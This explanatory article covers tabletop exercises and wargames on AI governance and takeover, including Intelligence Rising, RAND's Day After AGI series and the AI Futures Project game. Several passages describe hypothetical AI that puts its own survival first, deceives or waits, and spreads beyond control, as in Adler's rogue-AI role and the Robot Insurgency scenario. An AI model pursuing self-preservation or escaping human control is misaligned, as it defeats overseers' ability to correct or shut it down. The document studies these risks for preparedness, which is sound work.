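# Tabletop exercises on AI governance and AI takeover: how to run them, what they show, and who should see the results

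## What a tabletop exercise is and who runs them on AI

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session, lasting hours rather than days, in which people take assigned roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In emergency planning, according to the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises*, the term means an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through what each would do. Since 2017 researchers have adapted the format to advanced AI, with participants playing governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself.

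Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one such session, in which a dozen people sat around a conference table and Adler played the AI. Others played the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027, largely by helping to build their own successors. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and Adler's character grew more capable from one round to the next. Adler first rolled dice to decide the AI's starting values. The result required Adler to put the AI's survival ahead of the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted, though the character was not evil.

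### What the players add

A tabletop exercise can start from the same premise as a written scenario, a forecast or a panel discussion. It differs from them mainly in who decides what the characters do. In a written scenario, the author decides for everyone. According to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), Herman Kahn and others at RAND, a US policy research organisation, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s, and Royal Dutch Shell's use of it in the 1973 oil crisis made it popular in business. It helps planners prepare for futures that are plausible even if they are not likely. A forecast also gives a date or probability for an event. In a panel discussion, participants give their views on what a president ought to do but do not have to deal with the consequences. In an exercise, one player is the president, must choose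 before the round ends, and then has to respond to what the other players chose in the meantime.

Those other players have their own aims. In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition in AI development, every team commits to its moves for the turn before learning what the others have done. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in which two teams, each playing a nuclear power, raced to build the most capable AI, and each feared what the other might do with it. By the simulated year 2026, they were close to a devastating showdown.

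Tabletop exercises use real people because one person thinking alone is bad at working out how several actors will respond to each other. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier writers on gaming and forecasting to describe when role-play is worth the effort. It is suited to situations where the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several actors, whose options nobody can list in advance, and where many complex organisations may have to work together. The decision makers should also be in conflict, and the expected changes should be large, because an analyst can extrapolate small ones from past cases. The development of advanced AI fits this description about as well as any subject does.

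Avin and colleagues also cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which both experts and novices did very poorly at predicting decisions in a conflict when they were only asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position. When people took on the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions came much closer to what the real parties had done. This is encouraging, but the researchers had real decisions to compare against, and nobody can yet do the same for an AI takeover. Military practitioners tend to be more cautious about prediction. The *Wargaming Handbook* from the CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, states that a wargame is not a forecasting tool.

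Some AI exercises involve very little rivalry. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND series in which all the players are on the same side, as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US President on national security. The players represent different departments and may disagree, but the surprises come from the scenario rather than from an opponent. Smith and colleagues justify games on different grounds from Avin and colleagues. They argue that a game helps when researchers do not yet know which factors in a policy problem matter or how they interact, because the players' decisions and arguments reveal this.

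### Three sizes of game

"Wargame" is a broader term than "tabletop exercise", and people use it loosely. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game* (2023) applies it to any interactive event that immerses human players in a scenario and binds them by rules, including games about natural disasters and economic cooperation. A game designer interviewed by the Hoover Institution called the concept "amorphous" and, when collecting wargames for an archive, includes games that their makers call simulations, tabletops or exercises. In this wide sense, a tabletop exercise is one of the smaller kinds of wargame.

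Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three sizes of exercise, which differ in length, preparation, and how much adjudication they need. Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves.

| | Decision game | Tabletop exercise | Full-scale wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One to two hours | Longer than a decision game; the main AI exercises take two to five hours | Several days, sometimes more than a week |
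| Preparation | The least of the three | More than a decision game | Months, up to a year or longer |
| Adjudication | Often none, or outcomes fixed in advance | Usually one facilitator, sometimes with structured rules | Often many referees, facilitators and note-takers |

In a decision game, the facilitator gives the players a prompt, asks what they would do, and then asks them why. The answers inform the discussion but do not change the story. The British used such games in the Second World War. Decision games work almost as well online as in person, and organisers sometimes use them to choose scenarios for longer games.

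A full-scale wargame can represent far more complicated interactions than a smaller game, but it takes a lot of experts' time. It often needs a white cell, a group who take part only as referees. Organisers of smaller games sometimes appoint one too, when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's impartiality. Longer games yield more detailed information, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not conclude that longer is better. Organisers have to weigh the detail they need against the time they can ask of people.

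Most AI exercises sit in the middle column because their subjects would justify a full-scale game, but their participants can spare only an afternoon. A game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts at a shorter version had not worked.

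The categories overlap at the lower end. RAND calls its AI sessions tabletop exercises, but by the criteria in the table they are close to decision games, because they last two hours, require no preparation from the players, and present a prewritten scenario in two turns. Since the second turn is prewritten, the results show less about how the players' own choices would have played out.

### AGI, misalignment, loss of control and takeover

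Most of these scenarios centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. TIME describes it as an AI that can perform almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require at least human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others focus on how quickly the system could move on to superhuman ability. A scenario designer has to pick one. A definition based on performance leads naturally to a game about jobs, armies and economic power, while one based on speed leads to a game in which governments have very little time.

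The first roll of the dice made Adler's character misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended. Adler says the session's organisers leave this to chance because they, like many AI researchers, believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, because its developers may notice the problem and retrain it or switch it off. The idea of loss of control has moved from research papers into legislation. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate.

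AI takeover is a narrower and worse outcome than loss of control. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the humans meant to direct them. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's digital infrastructure and undermine economies and militaries, and nobody knows the agents' goals. This is a loss of control, but whether it becomes a takeover depends on whether people recover the systems they rely on, which the scenario leaves open.

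### From a three-person role-play to company exercises

The AI work began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and did a role-play with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, the game "did not end well". Back in Cambridge, Avin developed the idea over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

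These early games were free-form. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for, and the facilitator decided the outcome. By early 2020, Avin and colleagues had tested the game at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. They wanted to explore possible futures and to train AI developers and policy staff to think about them. In one Cambridge game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and a universal basic income keeping the public mostly content. China was about to found a small city on Mars. AGI existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

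Free-form play depends heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, and the designers wanted something that other people could run and compare. In September 2019 a larger group, including the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, turned the role-play into a structured game during a five-day workshop in Oxford. This first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising had four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. An online version followed in spring 2020, during the pandemic, and in-person games resumed in 2022. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022.

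CSER presents Intelligence Rising mainly as a training workshop. Its designers want to persuade policy teams and students that AI could plausibly change society irreversibly, and to teach them the main lessons of AI governance research. They also study how these groups reason about the problem. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Their preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), reports that university courses and think tanks each hosted seven games, AI companies four and insurers two.

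The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, built the exercise that Adler played. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario with two endings that drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises involving hundreds of people. The group's *About Us* page reports that the exercise has since been run more than 30 times. It now starts in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Past players include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group runs it to inform its own thinking about how AGI might arrive. Because the exercise and the scenario have shaped each other, agreement between them is weak evidence for either.

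RAND came to the subject from national security. Its "Day After AGI" series, named for an older RAND method of crisis gaming, rests on the view that US policy on AGI will probably develop more through crises than through laws passed in advance. RAND therefore uses the exercises to identify what officials would want to have ready, including answers to the questions they would ask, capabilities they would need, and written plans. RAND published its report on four runs of Robot Insurgency in October 2025. It paid for the work with its own income and donations, some from philanthropists long active in AI safety. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions about AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of the model causing the trouble.

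Smaller organisers also run these exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium. Its account, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), describes a hands-on session on AI and national security that drew on the institute's own research. The same spring, students in Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative designed a half-day simulation with the campus Model UN club, according to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* (2025).

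AI companies also run their own exercises, but outsiders know much less about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were privately gaming out the political backlash that would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's "preparedness exercises" help it get ready for a range of circumstances and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

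## Choosing the question, the scenario and the players

The organisers of these exercises had different purposes. CSER mainly wanted to teach, for instance, while RAND wanted to find out what the US government should prepare. An organiser who settles the purpose first can use it to decide most of the design, including who should play, how strict the rules should be and how many sessions to run.

### Five purposes

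*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* summarises four kinds of policy game, which Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND researcher who specialises in such games, described in a 2020 review. Organisers use a system exploration game to learn how experts think a problem works and how it may develop, and an alternative conditions game to compare what players decide under different circumstances. They use an innovation game to find options that break with current practice, and an evaluation game to judge what players do against a standard. In *Building a Broader Base for Evidence-Based Acquisition Policymaking*, Bartels, Drezner and Predd (2020) add a fifth purpose, educating and communicating. They warn that each purpose may need its own design, so organisers often cannot reuse an existing one.

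To see how much the purpose matters, suppose a US company discovers that one of its AI models has copied itself onto computers the company does not control. This incident could serve all five purposes.

For system exploration, the question might be who in government would have to act and what they would need to know. The organiser would invite people from every organisation that might be involved, impose few rules and let them argue. This would produce a list of issues and how they connect. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions like this tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrower ones more often produce specific hypotheses.

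An alternative conditions game needs a narrower question, such as whether the President would be slower to order a shutdown if a Chinese competitor were one month behind the company instead of two years. A single session cannot answer this, so the organiser needs two versions of the scenario that differ only in the size of the lead, and similar groups to play each one. The facilitator has to give every group the same briefing and options, because any other difference could also explain why the groups chose differently.

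For innovation, the question could be how rival companies might hunt down the copies together without revealing trade secrets. Nobody has a good answer, so the organiser would want an unusual mix of players and let them propose tools and institutions that do not exist yet. A single session can produce ideas but cannot test them. In an essay on games in military education, Bartels looks at the most famous example, the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, which influenced the tactics of the Pacific war. The new ideas came from running games repeatedly over the years with different set-ups, roles and rules, while permanent staff did research between runs. Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, adds that the games did not predict the war or prescribe a strategy. Officers with authority still had to accept the results and act on them.

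An evaluation game might start from a draft government plan for recovering runaway AI models. The organiser would write down beforehand what counts as success, give the players the plan and choose a scenario hard enough to strain it. Bartels and colleagues describe a similar RAND game about a new "middle tier" route for buying military equipment. The players represented project managers, contracting officers, technical specialists and the forces that would use the equipment. They read descriptions of possible programmes, placed chips on a board to show their preferred purchasing route for each, and then rated the risk of failure. The game revealed potential problems with carrying out the policy. Bartels and colleagues say such a game is unlikely to predict outcomes directly but can expose pitfalls before a policy takes effect.

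Training differs from the other four because the designer already knows what the players should learn. If the lesson is whom a new adviser should call in the first hour, a very small game may be enough. Bartels describes classroom "mini-games" of 10 to 15 minutes, often with a single decision, which teach one concept well. Larger role-plays let experienced people learn from each other, but the instructor cannot follow every conversation, and players may leave convinced of something false. Bartels therefore recommends a discussion afterwards to correct mistakes. Correcting them is harder for AI takeover than for most military subjects, because the instructor has no real case to point to.

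Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, divides games more simply into those for teaching, exploration and analysis. These categories are enough to describe a game, but Bartels's longer list is more useful for designing one, because comparing two conditions requires different preparation from evaluating a plan.

Bartels and colleagues advise against using games to test minor policy changes or to estimate a precise figure. An exercise can help a government think about whether it wants the power to halt a training run, but the government cannot use it to work out what size of run should trigger that power.

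### What each assumption rules out

Players cannot overturn a scenario's premises, so an exercise cannot be used to learn anything about them. This limitation is acceptable unless the premises are what the exercise is meant to investigate.

An exercise cannot test decisions made before its starting date. When players join the AI Futures Project's exercise, China has already stolen a copy of the leading US system, so they cannot find out whether better security would have prevented the theft. An earlier start would let them explore that, but they might then run out of time before anything dangerous happens. Backcasting, which RAND's facilitators use in some sessions, partly solves this problem. Players start from an outcome and ask what earlier action would have prevented or softened it. This gives the organisers the players' opinions about prevention, but it does not test those ideas against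 an opponent.

The length of time a scenario covers also matters. The Cambridge role-play that ended in 2035 left time for a universal basic income. A scenario that covers only one week cannot show how a society would adapt.

Designers also have to decide what stays the same. RAND tells its players to assume that technology, world politics and the mood of US politics are much as they are today, unless the scenario changes them, and that today's vulnerabilities remain. This lets players use what they already know. But the assumption is less realistic in a scenario like Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents take control of factories around the world. If AI had become that capable, defenders would probably be using it too. An exercise that holds defences at today's level cannot test whether they would keep up with such attacks.

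The assumed level of AI capability can settle an exercise's outcome in advance. There is no loss of control to examine if people can easily switch the AI off, and the players' decisions make no difference if it is unstoppable. Robot Insurgency came close to the second problem. Smith and colleagues report that participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI because it had already spread so far in the scenario. The designers had chosen how far it spread, so the players' pessimism is a reason to prepare early but not evidence that a real rogue AI would spread that far.

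Organisers need to choose the AI's goals with the same care. If every session starts with a misaligned AI, they learn nothing about how players treat a trustworthy one, including whether players shut it down needlessly. Setting the AI's values by dice roll, as in Adler's session, allows both cases.

Finally, the designer can start the game with a crisis or let the players' decisions determine whether one occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 simulation began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Starting this way guarantees that players spend their time on the emergency, but it cannot show how likely the emergency is or which decisions lead to it. In Intelligence Rising, teams develop AI over several turns, and any disaster follows from what they do. The organisers can then study the choices that led to the disaster,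 but they learn little about emergency response if the group avoids one.

Designers who supply the crisis may be tempted to put too much into it. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of course slides on game design, recommends keeping one or two dilemmas and cutting the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of AGI by China. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that no plan existed for any of these contingencies and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write. He may well be right that the US government has no plan, but writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible partly because the scenario combined several crises.

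### Who gets a seat

An actor with its own player can surprise the others instead of doing only what the script or the facilitator provides. In Robot Insurgency, the players disagreed about whether to confront China or work with it, but nobody played China, so the sessions could not show how it might answer an offer of cooperation. The Institute for Security and Technology assigned players to China as well as to US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department.

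More seats are not always better, because each one requires another player or team and gives the facilitator more moves to resolve in the same few hours. RAND's choice makes sense for studying what US officials would want to have ready, but would make little sense for studying whether two governments could agree to pause. The first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, with its two states and two technology companies, suits questions about competition between them much better than questions about public opinion or smaller countries, because nobody plays the public or those countries.

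Organisers have to decide whether someone should play the AI. If nobody does, the AI is an event that the other players respond to, like a natural disaster. That may be enough if the organisers want to know how quickly agencies can isolate a data centre. But much of the worry about AI takeover concerns an AI that lies, waits for a better moment or offers a deal, so an exercise about deception needs a person to make those choices. The result then depends heavily on that person's idea of how a superhuman system would think, and a timid or theatrical player can change the whole session.

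Organisers also have to choose between officials and analysts. Officials know what their departments can legally do, how long approvals take and which colleagues would object. They might also use the lessons later. Their time is scarce, though, and many know little about AI. Analysts are easier to recruit and often understand the technology better, but they may have a department use powers it lacks or act faster than it could. The course slides list this mismatch between player and role as a common pitfall, and suggest matching roles to expertise and briefing players clearly on their constraints.

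How strictly players should keep to their roles depends on what the organiser wants from them. In strict role-play, a Treasury Secretary defends the Treasury's interests even when the player privately disagrees. This brings out conflicts between institutions, and the experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong give some reason to think that it also brings group decisions closer to real ones. RAND asks only for light role-play. Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their position, but they can depart from these and don't have to follow the example of any past or present office-holder. This lets experts contribute whatever they know, but RAND learns less about what a particular administration would do, since a player who steps outside the role may propose something no real Treasury Secretary would.

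### RAND's Day After format

RAND's Day After AGI series shows how these choices fit together. RAND uses the series to find out what officials would want to have ready, which in Bartels's terms is mostly system exploration. Smith and colleagues refer readers to chapter 12 of RAND's 2003 book *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* for a fuller account of the older method behind the series' name.

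Each two-hour session has 10 to 16 participants. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor who had called the meeting. Scenarios are normally set 12 to 18 months ahead, because AI is improving quickly and RAND wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon. Robot Insurgency was set even sooner, with runs starting in spring 2025 and a first turn in late 2025 or early 2026. A near-term date makes the crisis feel concrete, but the scenario goes out of date within a year.

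In the first turn, a subject expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences. In the second turn, the situation usually gets worse, though sometimes it only takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat the same steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions. The players also discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, much as real principals do. This saves time, but it steers the players towards options the designers have already thought of, so the format is less useful for finding new ones.

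RAND kept the format light so that it could repeat the exercise with many audiences. Nobody knows which parts of government or the economy AGI would affect most, so the researchers valued a wide range of experience over a long session with one group. A senior official who would refuse a two-day wargame may agree to two hours with no preparation. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a single scenario about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total, or about 12 per session.

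Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers working on the series, describes its aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and argues that each run adds data about how people reason when technology moves faster than they can follow. Repetition does help separate one group's preoccupations from concerns that recur across runs. But the team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action across the Robot Insurgency runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are good practice in an exploratory game, but would spoil the comparison in an alternative conditions game.

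RAND began recruiting for Robot Insurgency with current and former officials whose present or last office had worked substantially on AI policy. It then added agencies with major national security responsibilities that AGI might affect. Next, it followed up recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts, and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, even if their latest job had not directly involved it. Current officials came from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Most were civil servants, and several were military officials. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from more than one administration. RAND looked for outside analysts in universities and think tanks. It scheduled a session only when it was confident of getting at least ten people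 with varied backgrounds.

Smith and colleagues break down the four runs as follows. "Principals" are current or former top-level officials, and "analysts" come from RAND and other research organisations.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
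| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two thirds of the players were analysts, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of people with government experience. The third run had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. These figures do not quite fit the paper's description, in which two groups included principals in roles they knew firsthand and the other two mixed former principals with analysts.

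The mix of players affects how far the results can be trusted. Officials in the fourth run could say from experience what a department would refuse to do, while the analysts in the third run mostly had to guess. A concern that both groups raised is less likely to be a quirk of one profession. A point that only the analysts raised would need checking with someone who has worked as an official.

### Signs of a poor design

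The most serious design fault is a scenario that determines the answer to the question in advance. Rubel warns that a game built to validate an idea top leaders favour will validate it, whether or not it has merit. An AI company could easily make this mistake by testing its emergency plan against a scenario in which its monitoring always catches the problem in time. Before the session, the organiser can write down what the players would have to do for the plan to fail. If nothing they could do would count as failure, the exercise demonstrates the plan rather than testing it. The course slides suggest starting from a question instead of a preferred plan, and adding a reviewer to criticise the design.

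A missing actor is easier to spot, because players keep asking the facilitator what someone who isn't in the room would do. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse dangerous AI models quickly, and many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with AI companies. Yet AI companies do not appear among the groups RAND recruited from. The players could agree that a partnership would be useful, but no company had a seat in the exercise, where it could have set conditions or refused.

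When all the participants share one view, it is harder for them to notice, because the discussion goes smoothly. RAND tried to counter this by mixing AI specialists with non-specialists and by drawing on several departments and administrations. But it also relied on recommendations and on people already interested in AI, so an official who regards AGI as a fantasy was less likely to be invited, although such a person could well sit on the real committee and slow its response. An organiser interviewed by War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued for including people from outside the usual policy and defence circles because they see the issues differently, and admitted that finding them takes work. For an exercise on AI takeover, that means inviting at least one person who doubts the premise, in a role with enough authority to delay a decision.

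## Running the turns and judging the moves

Most tabletop exercises on AI run for several turns. In each turn, the players learn the state of the world, decide what to do and find out what happened. How the facilitator runs the turns determines how much of the final story comes from the players.

### One turn, step by step

A turn opens with a briefing. Before the first turn, players must also learn their roles. Avin and colleagues tried two ways of teaching roles in the free-form games that preceded Intelligence Rising. Sometimes the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role and discuss the questions that interested the player, which could take five hours for a group of ten. The quicker way was to announce the roles, describe the setting and ask the players to do their own reading.

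Each team then deliberates in private. In the first round of Intelligence Rising, this takes about ten minutes. According to the game's briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, teams get into character, go to their "headquarters", devise a strategy and choose their opening moves.

Next, the teams negotiate. They can trade, threaten, form alliances and promise restraint, but they do not have to keep their word. When time is up, every team commits to its moves by giving them to the facilitator. A company may promise its rivals a pause and then submit a secret research project, so the note-taker should record both the promise and the move.

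Avin and colleagues asked players for actions that were realistic but not overly conservative. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10 percent chance of doing. If players always pick the most likely move, the game leaves out the kinds of surprises that happen in real history.

The facilitator then decides the results of the moves and describes the new state of the world, which becomes the briefing for the next turn. Everyone hears the public results, and teams learn the results of their secret moves privately. The free-form games usually had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years.

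After the last turn, the facilitator holds a debrief and reveals whatever was still hidden. The players judge how well they served their roles' goals and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The briefing slides describe a version of Intelligence Rising with four teams: the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. The first structured version had two people on each team: a president and a defence chief for each government, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory for each company. Splitting the roles lets people in the same organisation disagree and creates links across organisations. Avin and colleagues saw alliances form between the heads of rival laboratories.

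When teams move simultaneously, they have to act on guesses about what their rivals are doing, much as real governments and companies do. If they moved one after another, the last team would know too much about what the others had done.

Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, but it can propose anything, including a law, a cyberattack or a treaty. The limit creates what *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* calls an "attention economy", in which leaders cannot deal with everything at once. A president who uses both actions on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety.

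Research instead follows a "technology tree", which shows which advances depend on earlier ones. Teams move along it by assigning their AI researchers, which the game calls "talent". A team can pursue basic research, which opens up later technologies, or turn what it already has into products and capabilities. For example, the first level of language technology lets a team publish a paper on a general language model to gain one unit of talent, sell a text-completion product to gain one unit of budget, or build automated propaganda to gain one unit of soft power. The designers wanted to see how companies weigh risky basic research against near-term profit, and how everyone behaves when researchers are scarce.

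Dice decide whether research succeeds. In the first structured version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had assigned. The later briefing slides specify six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. If one success is enough, the chance of succeeding with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 percent for one die, 56 percent for two, 70 percent for three and 80 percent for four. Each extra unit of talent adds less than the one before, so a team has some reason to spread its talent over several projects. If the facilitator decides that a project is hard enough to need two successes, the chance with four dice falls from 80 to 41 percent, so that decision can matter as much as the team's allocation.

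The game tracks four resources for each team. Hard power supports military action, while soft power helps a team shape public opinion, attract talent and pass laws. Teams use cyber power to attack rivals' systems or defend their own, and they spend their budget to strengthen the other three resources. Policy actions change a team's resource levels, which the facilitator uses to resolve later policy actions, so an early lead tends to grow.

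Teams can also act in secret, and the facilitator then resolves the action privately. The designers wanted to learn what makes an organisation hide its research, and how others respond when they suspect this. The briefing slides require at least one of the two policy actions to be public, so rivals always have something to react to.

Another number represents the condition of the whole world. Avin and colleagues first called it "world chaos" and used it to cover the harm AI does to people outside the deal, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from inequality or climate change. In the later slides it became "global stability". Everyone loses if it reaches zero, or if any team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. A team wins by developing such a technology safely, or by keeping one of its resources three points above the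 next highest for a full turn.

Under the rules in the slides, teams must assign all their talent to either research or products every turn. A team that wants to stop its own AI work therefore has to use a policy action or persuade the facilitator to make an exception. Players have agreed on pauses, but the rules make racing the default. Anyone who cites the game as evidence that companies will keep racing should account for this.

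The designers adapted the game for online play using Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and changed several rules at the same time. They wrote down formal conditions for winning and for collective loss. They reduced the technology tree to two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Avin and colleagues had noticed that players of the earlier version felt overwhelmed by the number of research options and sometimes chose at random. The online version also introduced "concerns", predefined harms from AI products that players can try to reduce.

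The facilitators kept these rules when they returned to in-person play, and players used laptops or phones to see the game materials. The facilitators found players more engaged and more creative in person, partly because teammates argued with each other more. Online, the facilitators struggled to follow the many parallel video calls and private messages. They did not think the format changed the stories that emerged. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", which sets out options for governing advanced AI much as the technology tree sets out research.

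The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality so that players would take rapid change seriously. The short timeline also kept world politics recognisable. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the game's schedule was closer to what had happened than their own estimates.

### The AI Futures Project's game

One of the main roles in the AI Futures Project's game is the AI itself, which nobody plays in Intelligence Rising. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's call for a developer to build an online version, lists other roles including the US President, China and the chief executive of the leading AI company. The game takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. A prospective developer who replied to the call pointed out that much less is public about its rules than about those of Intelligence Rising.

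The AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027 of its scenario because it considers this the last period for which the scenario is anything close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to make major interventions before a company has automated AI research, but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

In Intelligence Rising, the speed of AI progress depends on allocations and dice, whereas in the AI Futures game, the AI improves at the pace set out in AI 2027, with each 30-minute round representing a few months. With a fixed schedule, the facilitator doesn't have to decide how fast research advances, and every group faces similar time pressure. But because the speed is set in advance, the game cannot show whether rivalry speeds up research. When players take actions that should slow progress, such as agreeing to a pause or bombing data centres, the facilitator has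 to decide how far to depart from the schedule. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as one would expect from the schedule unless the players stop it.

Adler's account of playing the AI, subtitled "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence", appeared in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the session. The organisers had picked the other participants to play people with influence over AI, drawing on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each pursued their character's goals, though the group hoped to reach a peaceful ending.

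Adler's AI put its own survival first, though a luckier roll of the dice might have given it the same values as humans. This goal is a cleverly chosen form of misalignment, because such an AI has little reason to harm anyone until someone threatens to switch it off or replace it. Whether the other players ever see the problem therefore depends partly on how they treat the AI. The goal also puts the AI in an awkward position, because one of the skills that improved each round was training more powerful AIs, and a successor might not care about its predecessor's survival.

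Adler acknowledged, "I'm not actually a superintelligence," and thought that a real one would probably have made better plans throughout, and that the AI character should soon have become smarter than the person playing it. Still, Adler found that trying to succeed as a misaligned AI gave an interesting view of the problem, and credited the session with changing how Adler thinks about AI risk. This is good evidence that the role can affect the person who plays it, but much weaker evidence about what a misaligned AI would do, since it comes from one player in one session, acting on one roll of the dice.

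### Ways to decide what happens

The facilitator's job is hard because there is little time to judge each move. In Intelligence Rising, four teams each take two open-ended policy actions and make one research allocation per turn, which gives the facilitator twelve items to rule on. A round lasts about half an hour, and the teams need much of that for discussion. If the facilitator spends ten minutes on rulings, each item gets 50 seconds.

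Organisers can choose among several methods of adjudication, and many exercises mix them.

| Method | Speed | Consistency | Where bias enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's judgement | Fast | Low, especially between facilitators | One person's picture of how the world works |
| White cell | Slow, because referees have to confer | Higher if the same referees return | Views that the referees share |
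| Argued odds with dice | Slow unless someone limits the arguments | Same procedure each time, but the odds vary | Persuasive speakers and the referee's choice of odds |
| Fixed rules | Fast once people know them | High | Assumptions the designer wrote in beforehand |

Most AI exercises rely on a facilitator's judgement because it is the only method that can handle any move immediately, but this makes the facilitator a kind of player. Downes-Martin (2013) argued in *Adjudication* that the usual methods produce unreliable results on novel problems for which little experience or data exists, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear war. AI takeover is at least as novel as these examples. Downes-Martin's two main explanations were that designers wrongly assume adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are really dominant players, and that designers treat the players' decisions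 as the game's main output. If this is right, an organiser should record the rulings, and the reasons for them, as carefully as the moves.

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising used the same rules but differed over matters such as how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. Everyone loses if a transformative AI is not safe enough, so a facilitator's opinion on a question that AI researchers have not settled can decide whether the game ends in catastrophe. The facilitators compared notes between games, which probably made their rulings more alike but also less independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators, who also designed the game, push its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

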